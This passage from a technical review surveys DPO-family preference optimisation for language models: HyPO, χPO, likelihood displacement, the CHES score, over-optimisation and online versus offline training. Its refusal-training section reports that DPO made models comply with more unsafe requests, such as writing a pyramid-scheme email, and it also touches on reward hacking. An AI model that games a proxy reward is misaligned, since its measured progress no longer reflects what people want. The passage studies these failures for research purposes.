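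A follow-up experiment removed the shared features and used 500 independent responses, half of them in the data. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about their quality. Plain gradient descent on independent scores from a uniform start would have lowered that average, as in the first example of this section, so the optimiser or the starting point probably contributed to the increase.

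DPO is right to promote C only if the linear assumption is true. If C were a bad answer, the comparisons between A and B would look exactly the same, and DPO would promote C just as much. For example, people may prefer a 40-word summary to a 25-word one without preferring a 100-word summary to the 40-word one.

### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

One remedy for unbounded drift in DPO is to discard every policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds 2R′/β and run DPO on the rest. Song and colleagues prove that this gives DPO the same kind of guarantee as RLHF. Nobody can check every policy a network might represent, so their practical method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises the DPO loss plus λ × KL(π ‖ πref).

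Each update first computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs. The policy then generates two new responses to each prompt, and the policy and the reference model both score them to estimate the KL divergence. The new responses need no labels or reward model.

In the first example of this section, even a very small λ breaks the tie. Among all the policies that make A three times as likely as B, the one with the lowest KL divergence gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. The penalty keeps C close to its probability under the reference model, but contains no information about whether C is a good answer. This is cautious, but it would be the wrong choice if C were the best answer.

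The team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, making one pass over the preference data, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

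These are averages over three runs. For the smaller model, the win rates varied between runs by about 2.5 points for each method, so a difference of 4 points is only suggestive. The result for the larger model is clearer, with standard deviations of 0.4 points for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO. Both methods used β = 0.05, so DPO with a larger β might have reached a similar divergence and win rate without sampling.

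HyPO also improved a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters. It raised the model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0 to 30.7, while DPO raised it to 28.4. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. In this experiment, HyPO had an extra penalty on long responses, so the KL penalty may not account for all of its advantage over DPO.

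Generating fresh samples makes training much slower. The chat model took 3 hours to train with DPO and 18 with HyPO on the same eight processors. HyPO still avoids a reward model and a critic, but it loses much of the speed that made DPO attractive. Its summaries also had a lower win rate than PPO's in earlier work with a similar set-up. Song and colleagues say their theory may therefore not explain all the benefits of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model might generalise better.

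### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep training fully offline and change the penalty. If z is the ratio π(y|x)/πref(y|x), the KL divergence is the average of log z over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence is, apart from constants, the average of z. A response that has a probability of 0.1 under the policy, a million times its probability under the reference model, adds 1.4 to the KL divergence and 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

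Their method, χPO, follows the derivation of DPO with both penalties in the objective. The best policy for a reward r then satisfies

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as log Z does in DPO. The new loss is therefore the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z, plus clipping of very large differences. The KL part is necessary because the best policy under a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, in which case the reward cannot be recovered from the policy.

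The extra z makes a large rise in probability count for much more. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response in a pair, β is 0.1, and the probability of the second response does not change. DPO fits this preference when the first response has become 58 times as likely as before, and χPO fits it when the response has become 3.7 times as likely. More generally, if rewards span a range R, the optimal ratio is at most about 1 + R/β with the combined penalty and can reach exp(R/β) with KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

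Changing the formula does not by itself determine how much probability C receives. In the example with three equally likely responses, policies that give C anything from no probability to nearly all of it minimise the χPO loss. Huang and colleagues therefore also assume that implicit rewards lie within a fixed range for every response, including unseen ones. C's probability can then rise to only a modest multiple of its reference value. For a real network this remains an assumption, because the clipping in the loss applies only to recorded pairs.

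Under these assumptions, χPO needs only single-policy coverage, which means it can compete with a good policy if the data cover that policy, even if they don't cover every other policy it might have chosen. Quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the amount by which χPO falls short of the good policy.

In one of their examples, a reference model writes a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one of them is excellent (worth 1) while the other is worthless. A fourth response, also worthless, has the remaining probability. About 13% of datasets with 1,000 pairs contain neither rare response, and from these datasets no method could tell which of the two is the good one. If training favors the worthless one and β = 0.05, a model trained with DPO writes it about 96% of the time, whereas a model trained with χPO writes it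 about 0.5% of the time and nearly always writes the decent response.

Raising β to 0.2 would cut DPO's figure to about 1%, but the policy would then stay too close to the reference model and produce the other worthless response 7% of the time. Huang and colleagues extend the example so that no value of β works well for DPO, and show that adding a supervised term to the DPO loss does not fix this.

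They also trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the results. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

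DPO and χPO perform almost equally with the usual settings, shown in the first row. The large differences appear when training runs for longer or β is very small, so χPO seems more useful for limiting the damage from bad settings than for getting a better model from good ones. A small β is not always disastrous for DPO, however, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best for their larger Llama model.

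The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any offline algorithm when no single reward can explain the preferences, as when they form a cycle. They construct two sets of preferences that are indistinguishable from the data, and every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however many pairs it has.

### Does the separation hold up?

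Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage would not be enough for RLHF, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and still make some responses far more likely than the reference model does. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove a result that suggests otherwise in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025). Their method fits a reward model to fixed preference pairs and uses the policy that is best under that model, with no allowance for uncertainty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. With β fixed, the method then needs a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the optimum.

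The error bound for this method, however, includes a factor of exp(1/β), as Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. This factor is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. The conjecture is therefore wrong about what is possible with β held fixed, but the worry behind it remains reasonable when β is small. This factor also explains how Huang and colleagues can call the KL penalty too weak. They judge policies by reward alone, and coming close to the highest reward requires β to shrink as the dataset grows.

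Ji and colleagues analyse an algorithm that avoids the exponential factor through pessimism. It subtracts a penalty from each response's estimated reward, with larger penalties for responses that appear less often. They prove that its error is close to the lowest possible. But the algorithm learns from numerical rewards, not preferences, and it chooses from a short list of responses, so it can count how often each one appears. In a preference dataset for a language model, most responses appear once or not at all.

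If DPO were restricted to policies that correspond to rewards between 0 and 1, it would produce the same policy as Wu and colleagues' method, and so would have the same guarantee without sampling. The difference that Song and colleagues prove therefore comes from DPO's freedom to assign extreme implicit rewards to responses outside the data. Ordinary language models have that freedom, and a KL penalty on fresh samples is one way to limit it.

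Some of the limitation comes from the pairs themselves and applies to any algorithm. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error of every method that learns only from labelled pairs sampled from the starting policy. In the worst case, once the dataset is large, the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the learned one is at least of order C/n, where C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the ideal one and n is the number of pairs. If coverage is ten times worse, the same accuracy therefore requires ten times as many pairs. If a different model wrote the responses, C measures that model's coverage instead.

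The bound applies to RLHF as well as DPO if the reward model learns only from those pairs, because unlabelled samples from the policy add no information about what people prefer. It no longer applies once training includes new labels on the policy's own responses, since coverage can then improve from one round to the next.

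## When preferred answers become less likely

Preference pairs also don't determine whether training makes the recorded responses more or less likely. During DPO training, the preferred responses often become less likely even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses are lower after training than before.

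When the preferred response becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely, since probabilities add up to 1. This displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, for instance if "yes" replaces "Yes", and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### How one update can lower both responses

As the running pair showed, a pairwise loss can improve while both responses become less likely, as long as the dispreferred one falls faster. This explains why the loss allows the preferred response to become less likely, but not what causes it. Every DPO update also pushes the preferred response's likelihood up, so something else must be pushing it down.

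The downward push is a side effect of training against the dispreferred response. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights. A small step in the direction g_w − g_l changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

The first term raises the preferred response's log-probability directly. The second appears because the model uses the same weights for both responses, so lowering one can lower the other. Suppose g_w is (1, 0) and g_l is (2, 1). The preferred log-probability then changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the dispreferred one by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap widens by 2, but both responses become less likely. The preferred response can become less likely only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is larger.

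### One prompt and one word

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, long responses or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors. Their prompts presented a statement and asked the model to answer in one word whether it would say it. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt and one pair of one-word answers, then repeated this with different prompts.

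| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No, and Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No, and Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
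| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure, and Maybe, No and Never |

Forms of "yes" that differ in capitalisation or begin with a space are separate tokens. The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, in Llama-3-8B, was benign because nearly all the lost probability went to other forms of "yes". The harmful shifts occurred when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 within five steps.

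But that rise was brief. By step 25, two variants of "no" had together gained 0.99 in probability, which left almost nothing for Yes. The falls in the table are measured between any two points in training, and they often followed a large rise. Gemma-2B's preferred words ended training much more probable than they started, so the formal definition would not count those runs as displacement. The experiment still shows that a preferred answer can lose probability with few training pairs and short responses. Neither skipping the initial fine-tuning nor switching to IPO prevented the falls. With IPO, Yes had gained 0.50 in OLMo-1B by step 25.

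### How Yes can gain from No over Never

Before choosing a token, a language model converts the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector W, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the product h·W. Training the model to prefer No over Never moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. Whatever the two words share, such as a negative meaning, cancels out in the subtraction. The scores rise most for tokens whose unembeddings best align with what remains, and Yes may be among them.

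In a made-up example, No has the vector (−1, 1), Never has (−1, −1) and Yes has (1, 2), where the first number separates negative from positive words. No minus Never is (0, 2), so moving h in that direction changes the three scores in proportion to 2, −2 and 4. If the words start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the average change is 2.4. Each token's log-probability changes by its own score change minus this average, which is −0.4 for No, −4.4 for Never and +1.6 for Yes.

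In practice, training also changes the unembeddings, which tends to make No more likely, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. In Gemma-2B, the part of W_No − W_Never perpendicular to W_No was about 20 times as long as the part along it, so h moved mostly in directions unrelated to No.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement differently, starting from softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities. When gradient descent lowers one token's probability, it raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.8, the preferred token 0.15 and the dispreferred token 0.05. One step of size 1 against the dispreferred token changes these to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the preferred token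 loses probability even though the step did not target it.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is stronger when the dispreferred token is already unlikely. Training on fixed datasets should be especially prone to it, because the policy often assigns low probability to responses that people or other models wrote.

They tested this by training Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracking several kinds of response, including paraphrases of the recorded ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. They also tracked the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred responses. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Training had made already likely tokens even more likely, which might explain why some models end up repeating phrases.

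Razin and colleagues object that DPO also pushes the preferred token up at the same time. In the three-token example, adding that push gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, so the preferred token gains. They prove that the preferred token can never lose probability when each response is a single token, there is one training pair and h stays fixed. Squeezing alone therefore cannot explain the one-word experiments. It may still contribute in longer responses, where the two pushes mostly act after different preceding text and need not cancel as fully.

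Later work has extended the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images as well as text, traces the effect to dispreferred answers that are too easy to reject. DPO gives such pairs little weight, but often still enough to push against the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same framework to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new responses at every iteration, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. Harmful updates are therefore not confined to training on fixed datasets.

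### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Each position in a response has its own hidden embedding. Adding these up gives one vector for the preferred response, H_w, and one for the dispreferred response, H_l. The score is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score is the similarity between the two responses minus the preferred response's similarity to itself. It is the expression for the effect of one update, with the sign reversed and the gradients replaced by hidden embeddings. A high score therefore predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability.

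The formula simplifies the exact expression, in which every product of two hidden embeddings has its own coefficient, which may be negative. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because about 70% of them were positive in the models and datasets they examined. The derivation also treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, although in a real network they all depend on the same weights.

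The CHES score nevertheless worked well on UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of chat comparisons. The researchers ranked its pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted the losses. Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other.

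CHES partly measures length, because almost all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with one another. A longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms and so raises the score. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B consisted of a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer. A normalised version of the score avoids this bias by averaging the embeddings instead of adding them.

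The score also treats each pair separately, but training on one pair can affect another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on a response also raised the likelihood of responses with similar meanings. With many pairs, these side effects can interfere with one another, and the paper suggests this interference as a possible cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that adding a pair can make the likelihood of another pair's preferred response fall further, even if the two pairs do not contradict each other.

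### Training a model to refuse

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every request in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

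After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on requests held out from training. Before training, Llama had written two refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email afterward.

Stale responses alone cannot explain this. The model being trained had written both responses in every pair, so the data were on-policy at the first update, and one pass over about 370 requests takes only about 12 updates. The policy changed a lot in that time, however, so the pairs may have become stale towards the end. Regenerating them might have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

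Another comparison suggests that the contrast within each pair mattered more than where the responses came from. The researchers also trained on pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, written by other models and labeled by people. These responses were off-policy from the start, but the preferred ones became more likely and refusal rates did not fall. The learning rate was five times lower in these runs, so the comparison is not exact.

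### Remedies

Razin and colleagues tested two remedies on the refusal data. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores (fewer than 20 pairs). The second added a supervised term that directly raises the log-probability of the preferred response, as SLiC's term does when its target is that response. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability.

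| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO, labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering and the supervised term both prevented the drop in refusal rates, and filtering raised the rates more. With filtering, the preferred refusals in the dataset still became much less likely, so the model presumably gave other refusals instead. The supervised term kept the preferred refusals likely.

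CHES filtering worked only when the researchers kept no more than about 15% of the pairs. It tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, so the judge's labels alone might have identified many of the same pairs. Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps with general instruction-following, where DPO often works well without filtering.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), keeps all the pairs and changes the loss. In the DPO loss, it replaces the relative margin h with

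h − λ max(0, log πref(yw|x) − log π(yw|x))

The extra term is zero unless the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. In the running pair, h = 4 and the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 1, so λ = 5 gives an adjusted margin of 4 − 5 × 1 = −1. With β = 0.1, the loss is then 0.744, above its starting value of 0.693, so the model can no longer reduce the loss in this way. Razin and colleagues' analysis supports this approach, since giving the preferred response more weight adds an upward push on its probability.

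MixDPO, the method proposed in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), consistently outperformed DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term when training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. It presents pairs in order of difficulty and keeps the hard ones that filtering would remove. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues against discarding near-identical pairs, but it uses them only as evidence about which of two options is better and does not train on them with a loss that widens the margin.

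Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses in each pair before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on preferred responses, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer loss meant to limit displacement without removing data. It penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length. If the responses start at 0.3 and 0.4, training can move them to 0.5 and 0.2 without penalty, because this still leaves 0.3 for all other responses. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% and scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%, in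 relative terms. It also normalises the DPO loss for length, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) presents SquaredPO, which gives each response its own β. This β rises as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. After four passes over Reddit summaries, a Llama model trained with SquaredPO beat its starting version in 51.0% of comparisons, against 34.7% for DPO. After one pass, SquaredPO won 50.8% and DPO 51.8%. SquaredPO therefore prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the starting model. Preferred responses still lost probability, though less than with DPO.

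### When a fall is harmless or even right

A large fall in a response's probability can come from only a few of its tokens. Im and colleagues measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were smaller than 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically about 10. If one token's log-probability falls by 10, the whole response becomes about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. They think this explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses less likely.

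Sometimes the preferred response should become less likely, because a response can win a comparison without being good. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, RLHF's best policy lowers the probability of the middle response, slightly when β = 1 and almost to zero when β = 0.1. If the dataset compared only the responses with rewards of 0 and 1, ideal training would make both less likely.

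Pipano and colleagues prove a related result for a version of the RLHF objective in which the KL penalty applies only to recorded responses. They show that this version leads to the same DPO loss as the usual objective. If some unrecorded response has a reward at least as high as the recorded ones, every optimal policy for this version gives each recorded response at most 37% of its reference probability. They treat this as a defect, because the penalty should cover all responses. But when a better answer exists outside the data, a developer would want probability to move towards it.

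The pairs contain no direct evidence about unrecorded answers, so DPO can make a good one more likely only if the model happens to generalise correctly, as in Song and colleagues' example with linear features. In the refusal experiment, the preferred responses were mostly good answers, and much of the probability they lost went to harmful ones. Razin and colleagues add that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, where few responses are correct. Keeping the preferred answer likely makes sense in such cases, but if both recorded answers are poor, a supervised term or DPO-Positive would help keep a poor answer likely.

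## Over-optimisation and the gap between offline and online training

Training can improve a policy only by moving probability away from the reference model's usual responses, but it can move too much or move it to the wrong responses. Quality then tends to rise and later fall, even though the training objective keeps improving. This is called over-optimisation, and it affects both offline and online training, which makes the two harder to compare. If one run has passed its best point and the other has not reached it, we learn little about the methods by comparing their final checkpoints.

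### Quality plotted against KL divergence

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires judging many checkpoints, which is expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to score well on a proxy.

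As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the score followed

d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and its training data. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4, and by a divergence of 55 the whole gain has gone. More labels for the proxy led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A larger policy performed better overall but peaked at almost the same divergence.

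Later studies also plot quality against KL divergence, which they treat as a budget. Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence to compare different optimisation methods. Picking the best of 1,000 samples corresponds to a divergence of only about 6, while PPO needed far more to achieve a similar gain. A policy can also change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting quality. The height of the peak is easier to interpret, because higher quality is better regardless of the divergence.

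### How DPO, IPO and SLiC over-optimise

DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods still over-optimise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using each loss with seven values of β. They used the later version of SLiC, which includes the reference model. Each run made one pass over the data, or about 720 updates. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

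With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β often produced their best model after training on only a quarter of the data, so stopping after a single pass can be too late.

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. It moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation.

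IPO was the most resistant of the three losses to over-optimisation, while DPO and SLiC behaved alike. Azar and colleagues had predicted this, but the comparison somewhat favours IPO because, for the same β, it ended up closer to the reference model. Some of its runs may not have moved far enough from that model to start declining. In the GPO experiments, which covered a wide range of β for every loss, the peaks were about equally high.

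The formula from Gao and colleagues, with win rate in place of the gold score, fitted these results well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the conclusion that win rate rises and then falls, without favouring this particular formula.

Longer summaries account for only part of the decline. DPO tends to exaggerate people's preference for longer responses. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's loss to counter this changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, which explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards than in those of the larger models.

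The usual training statistics did not reveal over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the DPO loss does not depend on how the model distributes probability outside the recorded pairs, so it can fall while neither the win rate nor the divergence from the reference model improves.

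The fall in the probability of preferred responses was more informative. Rafailov and colleagues found another hump when they plotted win rate against this fall. Models improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, then got worse beyond a certain point. Some likelihood displacement therefore accompanied improvement, at least in this set-up, where the reference model had first been trained to imitate summaries.

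The cause of the decline is less clear than the pattern. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) distinguishes it from reward hacking in reinforcement learning and describes it as overfitting to the dataset. But overfitting usually means memorising examples over repeated passes, and here the decline often began during the first pass. Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute it to how little the pairs constrain the probabilities the model assigns to all other responses.

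They illustrated this with a recurrent network that chose paths through a small tree, where they could track the probability of every path. The network learned from three demonstrations and then trained on one preference pair. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the pair, and repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results.

Rafailov and colleagues also saw these humps beyond Pythia and summarisation, when they used DPO and SLiC to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the humps as common across methods of this kind and proposes ε-DPO, which adjusts the KL penalty. On Anthropic's data, ε-DPO achieved a higher best score than DPO.

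### The same loss with and without fresh samples

DPO and PPO differ in their loss and optimiser as well as in the source of the responses they train on. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by a team at Google DeepMind, compares offline and online training while changing only the source of the responses. Both use the IPO loss and start from the same fine-tuned model.

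The experiment works as follows.

1. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters learns from human comparisons. It stands in for human judges from then on.
2. The gold model relabels all the pairs in the original dataset.
3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters trains directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For online training, a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, learns from the same pairs. It then labels the two new responses that the current policy writes to each prompt.

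The gold model never labels the new responses, so online training receives no extra information about what the simulated judges prefer. Any advantage it has over offline training must come from the same labels that offline training uses. In a game or a simulator, an advantage for online learning is less surprising because each new attempt earns its true reward.

Online training ran for 4,000 updates of 32 pairs each, with τ = 0.1, which gives a target margin of 5. (The paper's main text gives the target as β/2, with β standing for τ, but the loss in its appendix implies the usual 1/(2τ), which Gorbatovski and colleagues also use.) For offline training, the team also tried other learning rates, larger values of τ and runs of 20,000 updates, and pooled the results. They measured each policy's win rate over 2,048 prompts against a strong fixed opponent that they had trained online with the gold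 model.

They repeated this on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Both kinds of training over-optimised on all four. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference in peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

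The peaks are stronger evidence than the comparison at equal divergence, given the warning about such comparisons. The tuning should also have helped the offline side, which had many more chances to produce a good checkpoint, although earlier work had already tuned the online settings extensively for summarisation. However, the proxy and the gold model are both T5 models, so their scores may partly agree on responses that neither has seen. A proxy's scores might agree less with human judgements, in which case online training would gain less.

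### Five possible explanations

Better coverage could explain the advantage of online training. An online run sees responses from many successive versions of the policy, which the fixed dataset lacks. In a test of this explanation, every pair from an online run was saved with its label, and a new policy was trained offline on the saved data. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, because both policies start from the same weights and make the same updates. The pairs were then shuffled, which changes their order but not their coverage.

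With IPO, the shuffled data improved little on the ordinary dataset and came close to online training only on Chatbot Arena. Coverage alone therefore does not explain most of the gap, and the point in training at which the policy sees each pair also matters. However, performance stayed about the same with light shuffling and dropped considerably only with heavier shuffling. Slightly stale responses may therefore be good enough, which Lanchantin and colleagues later tested directly by varying how often they refreshed the responses.

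Even where shuffled data works, it is not a practical substitute for online training, because producing the data requires an online run.

The team also tested whether low-quality responses in the original dataset explained the gap. They sampled new pairs from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs, for 20,000 updates at several learning rates, improved the fine-tuned model only slightly, and the resulting policies were far worse than the online policies that generated the pairs.

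The DeepMind team sees this result as a conflict with theory, because IPO's optimum is supposed to improve on μ, the policy that generated the data. They doubt the assumption that μ could generate any response. But even if that assumption holds, improvement isn't guaranteed, because IPO also penalises distance from the fine-tuned model, πref. The optimum's win rate against μ is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5 − τ × KL(μ ‖ πref). With τ = 0.1, this bound is zero or below once the divergence reaches 5. The penalty alone cannot explain the result, however, because the offline policies moved away from the fine-tuned model without getting much better.

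The explanation based on classification has two parts. The first, which turned out to be true, is that the proxy preference model distinguishes good responses from bad ones more accurately than an offline policy does. Proxies classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. A proxy has an advantage because it takes both responses as input together, whereas a policy scores them one at a time. The proxies were also more accurate on responses from online runs, but their accuracy declined as the policy moved away from their training data, which might explain part of the over-optimisation in online training.

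Policies that classified preference pairs better did not necessarily write better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the dataset's pairs had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones but classified fewer than half of those pairs correctly. No policy, online or offline, ranked its own responses reliably better than chance, which suggests that all of them were far from the theoretical optimum.

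The preferred responses in the dataset also became less likely in every experiment, most of all in offline training. Offline policies improved anyway, so their improvement did not come from copying those responses.

The IPO loss itself might have caused the gap, since it pushes down the probability of one response in each pair. The team therefore repeated the comparison with ordinary supervised training on the better response in each pair, which doesn't push any response down. Online training remained better on most datasets. On Chatbot Arena the two were about equal, and offline training was slightly better at high divergences. With the supervised loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap much better for this loss than for IPO, whose sensitivity to the order of the data may come from the contrast between the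 two responses.

Finally, the researchers tested whether larger policies make fresh samples unnecessary. They trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and compared each method's best results. On two of the three tasks, scaling up brought training on the shuffled online data much closer to online training. The gap between ordinary offline and online training also shrank, but more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would eventually close. The proxy stayed at 770 million parameters throughout, and a larger one would probably have improved online training and widened the gap.

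### Pairs from close to the starting model

The team found no single cause, so they looked for offline data that worked better. They compared four sources of pairs, all labelled by the gold model.

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Roughly, the fine-tuned model wrote both (the original dataset) | Hard to beat |
| The fine-tuned model and an online policy after 800 updates | About as good, depending on the task |
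| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 updates | Worse |
| An online policy after 4,000 updates wrote both | Worse |

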